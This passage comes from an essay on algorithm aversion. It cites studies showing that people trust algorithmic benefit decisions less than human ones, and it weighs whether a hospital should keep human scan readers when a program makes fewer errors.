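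Public attitudes can also matter because they affect what people do. Longoni and colleagues found that people were less willing to apply for benefits after reading about an algorithm's failure than after reading about a person's. On a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), the average for disability benefits was 3.15 after the algorithm's failure and 2.63 after the person's. For family benefits, the averages were 3.97 and 2.93. If 2 per cent of the 10,000 patients with tumours stayed away because a program would read their scans, 200 would go undiagnosed, twice as many as the program misses. The hospital would then have a strong reason to keep human readers, even if the patients' fear was mistaken.

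The hospital might be able to reassure those patients instead. In one of the benefits studies, participants held algorithms to a harsher standard, except when a person made the final decision. But they never learned whether that person would catch any errors. A hospital that had a doctor sign off the program's readings without looking at the scans would exploit people's trust without making patients with the rare type of tumour any safer.

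People also have some right to decide which risks they run, even if their reasons are poor. A patient may choose a human reader despite a higher chance of a missed tumour. It is harder to justify making that choice for others. If the Copenhagen staff applied their limits strictly, they would accept a colleague who was wrong about 110 patients in 1,000 and reject a program that was wrong about 70. The staff's discomfort with machines would not be a good enough reason for the 40 additional errors.
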